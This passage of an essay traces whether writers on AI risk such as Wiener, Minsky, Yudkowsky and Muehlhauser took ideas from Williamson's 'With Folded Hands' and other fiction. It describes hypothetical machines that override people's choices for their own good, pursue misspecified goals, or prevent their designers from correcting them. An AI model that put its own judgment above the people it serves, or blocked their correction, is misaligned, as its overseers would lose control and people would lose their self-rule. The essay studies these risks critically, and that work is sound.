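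The Council is trying to serve the ants by the ants' own standards, but Conitzer doubts that its question has a meaningful answer, because ants that could understand relativity would be very different from real ants. If the Council gave up on that question and maximized pleasure minus pain, it would be acting mostly on its own opinion of what is good for the ants.

If a machine were far more intelligent than people, it might therefore be hard to tell whether it was serving or ruling them. It could follow every order and still have to settle most questions itself, because nobody had known enough to give orders about them. People could keep control by limiting the machine to actions they understood, as the ants did with the fungus, but they might suffer for it in the same way. Self-rule can also do harm in Williamson's story, where the people of Wing IV governed themselves until a war killed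 most life on the planet.

### Self-rule as part of the objective

Anyone who thinks the humanoids' objective was at fault can reply that people value running their own lives, so a correct objective would include that value. A machine with that objective would step back without being ordered to.

How far this answers Underhill depends on how the objective includes self-rule. Suppose a machine rates the careers open to a young woman out of 100 and adds 30 points to whichever one she chooses. Its own pick for her rates 90. The machine lets her choose a career rated 70, because the bonus brings it to 100, but overrules her if she chooses one rated 50, because the bonus brings it only to 80. She is free as long as the machine rates her choice highly enough, much as Sledge was free as long as he didn't threaten the directive.

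Raising the bonus to 1,000 points would stop the machine from overruling her for the sake of a better career. But the machine would still overrule one person to prevent two others from losing control of their lives, because it treats freedom as something to maximize. The rebels' amendment does not permit this, since it makes freedom a limit on what the humanoids may do to anyone.

Some people would also choose to give up their freedom. Most of Underhill's neighbors welcome the humanoids, at least at first. A machine that respected their choices would have to move in and take over, while one that valued their independence might refuse to serve them, as Campbell's Machine does when it leaves. Either machine could claim to be acting for the sake of self-rule.

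Yudkowsky addressed these questions in a series of essays on what would make a good future enjoyable to live in, written in December 2008 and January 2009, in the weeks before he published *Value is Fragile*. *High Challenge* argues that such a future should replace dull work with better work instead of abolishing work. *Amputation of Destiny* discusses Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in great comfort alongside benevolent machines called Minds. Yudkowsky objects, much as Gay might have about her music lessons, that the Minds do nearly everything important, so the humans are no longer the main characters in their own civilization.

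*Free to Optimize*, another essay in the series, comes closest to Underhill's complaint. Yudkowsky worries that people would lose control of their lives if a superintelligence arranged everything for them, even if it did so well. He suggests that it might instead improve the background rules of the world and let people run their own lives within them, just as stable laws let citizens make plans.

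The technical writers therefore recognized the loss of freedom even though they were concerned with objectives. Yudkowsky counted control over one's own life among the things a good future must contain, so it is another thing that a machine's makers could leave out. Underhill would probably have liked living under Yudkowsky's proposal, because he could have opened doors himself and run his own business, even if he ran it badly. He might also have asked who had given the superintelligence the right to set the rules.

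## Whether writers on AI took the idea from fiction

Yudkowsky discussed Iain M. Banks's Culture novels by name, so we know he had read them. It is much harder to establish whether Williamson influenced him. The argument that human values are complex and fragile came sixty years after "With Folded Hands", so someone could have read the story in an anthology, forgotten it, and kept the idea.

Without a citation or a writer's own recollection, the best evidence would be a shared detail with no other likely source. If a writer on AI had described a machine that refuses to fit doorknobs, Williamson would be the obvious source. Describing a machine that operates on unhappy people's brains would be much weaker evidence, because many writers have imagined one. Shared mistakes are especially useful, which is why scholars compare copying errors to work out which manuscript a scribe copied.

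Citing a story proves only that the writer knew it by the time of writing. People often work out an idea and then look for a story to illustrate it.

### Wiener and "The Monkey's Paw"

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Within two years of Williamson's novelette, he was using stories to warn about machines. In a 1949 essay that Vice quotes, he wrote that the more independence people give a machine, the more it may defy their wishes, and that a genie will not willingly go back into its bottle. Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, also uses fairy tales, but his more immediate worry in the book was jobs. He expected demand for factory workers who only repeat a task to end abruptly, much as demand for Underhill's androids does.

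Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained how a machine's purpose could go wrong. Checkers programs that learned from experience could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Machines also act faster than people can follow, so an owner may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, which bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on a war game might win on points and destroy the country it was meant to defend. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere in time, they had better make sure they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it."

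He illustrated this with the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, and "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. In Jacobs's story, a man wishes on a dried paw for £200. An official then tells him that machinery at the factory has killed his son, and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy. The article also mentions Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who predicted that machines would come to dominate people, but it doesn't mention Williamson.

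Wiener retold these tales at greater length in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He wrote that magic "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected learning machines to be as literal. He also said that a partial view of human purpose had done little damage in the past only because people lacked the means to act on it fully. The example of safety and freedom illustrates the same point.

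The same book contains an argument close to the one about complexity. Wiener doubted that anyone could write a full set of rules for good translation, so he wanted a human expert to teach a translating machine by correcting it. He also thought that fail-safe devices help only against dangers somebody has already recognized.

Wiener openly credited the tales and thought they contained humanity's accumulated common sense about dangerous power. But his reasons for expecting trouble, such as the speed of machines and the lack of feedback, came from his own field. The genie and the monkey's paw in his examples also come from much older stories than Williamson's, and they grant wishes without looking after anyone.

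One image in *God and Golem, Inc.* resembles the life of Underhill's neighbors in Williamson's story, but Wiener could have found it elsewhere. He warned that the future would not be a comfortable hammock in which people lie while robot slaves wait on them. The word "robot" has an obvious source in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which Wiener mentions a few pages earlier, and people had been imagining a life of leisure with servants for thousands of years before Wiener or Williamson was born.

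### Minsky names the humanoids

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, named Williamson in his afterword to *True Names*, a novella by the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. The afterword dates from 1983, according to a post by Luke Muehlhauser that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Minsky's "Society of Mind" version of the epilogue, which differs slightly, followed in October 1984.

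Minsky expected people to stop writing programs step by step. They would express what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, and programs that understood their intentions would write the code. He thought this was risky because the more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more ways there are for their wishes to go wrong. His examples were Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw". He also warned that people deceive themselves when they think they have pure, uncomplicated wishes inside them and only need to express them more clearly. He thought people "simply aren't made that way".

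Minsky cited Williamson's humanoids as an example of what he called the ultimate risk, which comes when people build programs that achieve goals and also make themselves more powerful. The slightest careless mistake in the design could then lead the machines to put their own goals ahead of human ones. Those goals might be "allegedly benevolent", he wrote, as with the humanoids, whose purpose is to protect us from ourselves. He also cited the computer in the novel *Colossus*, which decides to save people from an enemy they don't suspect, and HAL in *2001*.

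This shows that Minsky, a leading AI researcher, knew "With Folded Hands" and thought it relevant to the goals of powerful machines more than twenty years before Yudkowsky set out his argument. He treated it as a story about machines that override people, rather than one about wishes that go wrong, like the monkey's paw. His remark about mixed wishes comes closer to the complexity of value, and there he refers to Freud.

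Yudkowsky could have come across Williamson's title in Minsky's afterword to *True Names*. A commenter on LessWrong mentions in passing that Yudkowsky first encountered the idea of a technological singularity, a sudden transformation of the world by superhuman intelligence, in that novella. But the novella came out in 1981, two years before Minsky wrote the afterword, so Yudkowsky may have read an edition without it.

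Minsky also calls the author of *Colossus* D. H. Jones instead of D. F. Jones. Anyone who repeated the wrong initial might well have taken it from him, so the mistake could have helped in tracing his influence.

### The djinn and the golem

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length proposal for designing a benevolent AI, thought that the old tales about wishes had misled people. He observed that much fiction about dangerous AI imitates stories about djinn, fairies and contracts with the Devil. In these stories the djinn resents taking orders and twists them, so a man who asks for a long life becomes a tortoise. A golem may feel no resentment but go wrong because it doesn't understand. It digs a ditch ten miles long, or polishes dishes until they are as thin as paper.

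Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he took the ditch and the dishes from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*. This debt to fiction is certain, because the detail is odd and he acknowledges its source. No comparable evidence connects him with Williamson.

Yudkowsky then described a wish as a region in a space of possible interpretations. Interpretations near the center do what the wisher meant, and those at the edges satisfy only the words. A djinn chooses the edge out of malice, while a golem chooses more or less at random because it can't see which interpretations a person would accept. He thought far too much of the debate about safe AI consisted of carefully worded wishes with endless special clauses. People cross the street every day without paving it over or devoting the rest of their lives to crossing it, so a mind can evidently avoid such mistakes. His solution was to build into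 the machine whatever produces people's wishes, so that it would arrive at the same wishes itself.

This already contains part of the later argument. But in 2001 he was fairly optimistic about the work involved, expecting even a hurried project to devote at least ten times as many programming hours to the rest of the AI as to friendliness. He knew the stories about literal wishes at the time, so they can't by themselves explain why he later thought the problem so much harder. They influenced him largely as something to argue against.

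The humanoids are neither resentful like the djinn nor confused like the golem. Yudkowsky acknowledged that some of the better fiction deals with a machine that has an unforeseen and inhuman tendency, or with a wish that goes wrong even though the machine obeys its spirit. Either description could fit Williamson's story, but Yudkowsky doesn't name any stories there. An appendix to the work lists fiction with relevant plots. A story's presence on that list would show that he knew it, but not that he took his argument from it.

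### A novelist who read the theorists

Fiction writers have also taken ideas from AI theory. In 1994 Roger Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel about a computer with almost unlimited power, which he later put online. The computer's designer, Lawrence, has ordered it never to let a human come to harm through its inaction. On the novel's web page, Williams promises a future with no war, famine or sickness, "and nothing to do", which could also describe Two Rivers.

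In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams looks back at his novel after reading people who were seriously planning for such a machine. He describes Lawrence's mistake in their terms. Lawrence has built a "seed AI", an AI that can improve itself, without getting its "Friendliness" right. Asimov's laws, which the machine follows, don't separate short-term goals from "supergoals", the goals that define what the machine is for. All three terms appear in *Creating Friendly AI*. The shared terms show where Williams's commentary came from, but not where the novel's ideas came from, since he wrote it seven years before *Creating Friendly AI* appeared.

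If Williams had never dated the novel, a reader might have mistaken it for a source of the theory, because he has since reinterpreted it in the theory's terms. He doesn't claim that the theorists learned anything from him, only that they were working on topics his novel touches on.

Williams thinks Lawrence's real failure was to build a machine that prevents him from fixing what is wrong. Sledge has the same problem on Wing IV. Williams doesn't mention Williamson in his commentary, and he could have come up with this plot without him. Both writers were responding to Asimov's robots, so their stories could be similar even if neither influenced the other.

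### The warning against fictional evidence

Yudkowsky's best-known statement about science fiction is a warning against relying on it. Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, trace the phrase in their title to his 2003 talk. He explained it in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time they began by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

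Yudkowsky objected that storytellers choose events that are exciting to watch. He quoted a 2002 paper in which Nick Bostrom points out that nobody makes films about humanity going extinct without warning, although this may be much more probable than a victory over an army of robots. He also objected that a story has to commit to one course of events, and parodied the alternative with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 percent.

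His most technical objection is that a possibility taken from fiction has been singled out without evidence. He calls the future in *The Matrix* a 100-bit proposition, meaning that it is one of 2^100 equally likely ways the future could go. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds in its favor. After 98 bits, the odds are still only one to four, but five more bits raise them to eight to one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the possibility worth discussing. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped gathering that evidence and has also stopped thinking about the other possibilities.

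Yudkowsky caught himself making a related mistake. Somebody argued that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent, and cited a character in one of Vinge's novels who had such a connection but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realized he was defending a fictional person's abilities as though they were facts. Vinge may have chosen how clever to make the character for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

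The sources he names in the essay are Bostrom's paper, George Orwell's essay on political language, and Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which is partly fictional. His reasons for thinking that values are complex come from elsewhere, mainly natural selection and Frankena's list of things people value, and they don't depend on any story.

But his warning is about what justifies a belief, and a justified belief can have a strange origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that he got the ring structure of benzene from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Nobody treats the daydream as evidence for or against that structure. Yudkowsky could likewise have taken an idea from Williamson and then found good reasons for it. The argument about Vinge's character also shows that a novel can influence someone's thinking for a while before he notices, so the lack of a citation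 is only weak evidence that a writer didn't take an idea from a story.

### Stories of his own

Yudkowsky often uses fiction, although he distrusts it. He made his main point about the complexity of wishes by imagining a burning building and an impossible machine, and he wrote the story "Failed Utopia #4-2" about men and women on separate planets.

There is no contradiction if the stories are used only to show what a goal allows. Readers can check for themselves that a wish to get the mother away from the building doesn't rule out an explosion, and it doesn't matter that the fire never happened. They can't learn from the story how often real wishes would end in explosions, because Yudkowsky decided what happened in it.

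In 2025 he went further with "On Fleshling Safety", a long dialogue between two machines called Klurl and Trapaucius. He made their names by swapping the beginnings of Trurl and Klapaucius, the names of Lem's engineers. The machines discuss the fleshlings, primitive creatures who can sharpen rocks. Trapaucius is sure that fleshlings will turn out to be "korrigible", as he calls it. Klurl keeps pointing out that minds could develop in many other ways, which Trapaucius has no grounds for ruling out. When they reach the planet, they find something very like the modern Earth.

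Yudkowsky asked readers to think of the dialogue as nonfiction with a fictional frame. One reader accused him of the fallacy he had named. The reader complained that Klurl's guesses keep coming true because Yudkowsky already knew how humans turned out, which makes Klurl look far better at prediction than his arguments justify. The reader compared it to a story that promotes prayer by having someone pray and then win the lottery. Another reader defended Yudkowsky, saying that Klurl claims only that Trapaucius is too confident, and that real examples are not fictional evidence.

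The defense supports the modest claim that a mind like a human's was possible. Humans exist, so Trapaucius was wrong to exclude it. But Yudkowsky chose to set the landing on Earth, so the landing doesn't show how likely such a mind was.

A different reader noticed that an author who writes both sides of a dialogue can leave out the opponent's best case. People who think current language models are fairly corrigible don't usually argue, as Trapaucius does, that obedience is the natural way for a mind to think. They argue that training has succeeded in getting the models to follow instructions, a pattern the models had already learned from human writing.

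The dialogue makes Lem a better documented influence on Yudkowsky than Williamson is, but the names in it show only that he knew Lem's engineers by 2025, about eighteen years after he published the essay on wishes. Lem's most relevant story, about recipes for happiness, came out in English in an anthology, so a reader could know Trurl and Klapaucius well without having read it.

### A history written backward

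Yudkowsky's own circle eventually connected his argument with Williamson's story. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), compiled a history of early ideas about the risks of AI in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). He listed "With Folded Hands" under 1947 as the first appearance of the "fragility & complexity of human values" in connection with the goals of machines. He also credited the story with the idea of perverse instantiation.

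These terms come from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Muehlhauser explains that the humanoids' rules had unintended consequences because human values are complex and fragile, and he cites works from 2008 and 2012 in support. He was using the theory to interpret the story. He doesn't say that anyone learned the argument from Williamson, and a citation from 2012 can't show where an argument published several years earlier came from.

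Muehlhauser's history includes Butler, Čapek and several novels but, surprisingly, omits Wiener, who had directly stated the problem of a machine's purpose in *Science* in 1960. If someone as well read as Muehlhauser could leave him out, later writers may have worked out for themselves a good deal that was already published. A list of dates can't show whether they did that or took the ideas from earlier writers. Muehlhauser thought that ideas of this kind had grown gradually as they passed from person to person. But when a reader asked what the history was for, he answered that it could also help people estimate how often others reach the same conclusions independently.

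The records that might show whether writers on AI took the idea from fiction are incomplete. Many of the ideas that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others later published first came up on the extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. Its members had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and Muehlhauser thought it would be nearly impossible to get everyone's permission to release them. If somebody on the list recommended Williamson to Yudkowsky or Bostrom in those years, the message may still exist but be unavailable to historians.

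Another reader accused Muehlhauser of cherry-picking because his list left out people who were skeptical of the danger. His selection of stories has a similar problem. He included works that contained an idea he recognized from later theory, and when someone suggested *The Terminator*, he left it out because he couldn't think of any important new idea in it. Anyone who searches this way is likely to find predecessors. The study that compared language models with fictional machines listed more than 700 works of fiction in which a machine makes an ethical decision. If each of 700 such works independently had a one in 200 chance of closely resembling a particular later theory by luck, an average of 3.5 would resemble it, and the chance of at least one match would be about 97 percent. If the chance for each work were one in 1,000, the chance of at least one match would still be about 50 percent.

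Williamson thought hard about what a perfect protector would do, and later writers could have reached some of the same answers by thinking hard about the same question, rather than through influence or luck. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) discusses the idea of machines managing humanity rather than destroying it. He writes that "Fiction reached it first" and names Forster, Williamson and Asimov.

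Minsky's afterword is the best evidence against the suspicion of hindsight, because he picked out "With Folded Hands" in the 1980s, before there was a theory of complex and fragile values for it to match. But he read it as a story about benevolent machines that put their own goals first, while Muehlhauser, who knew the theory, read it as a story about complex and fragile values.
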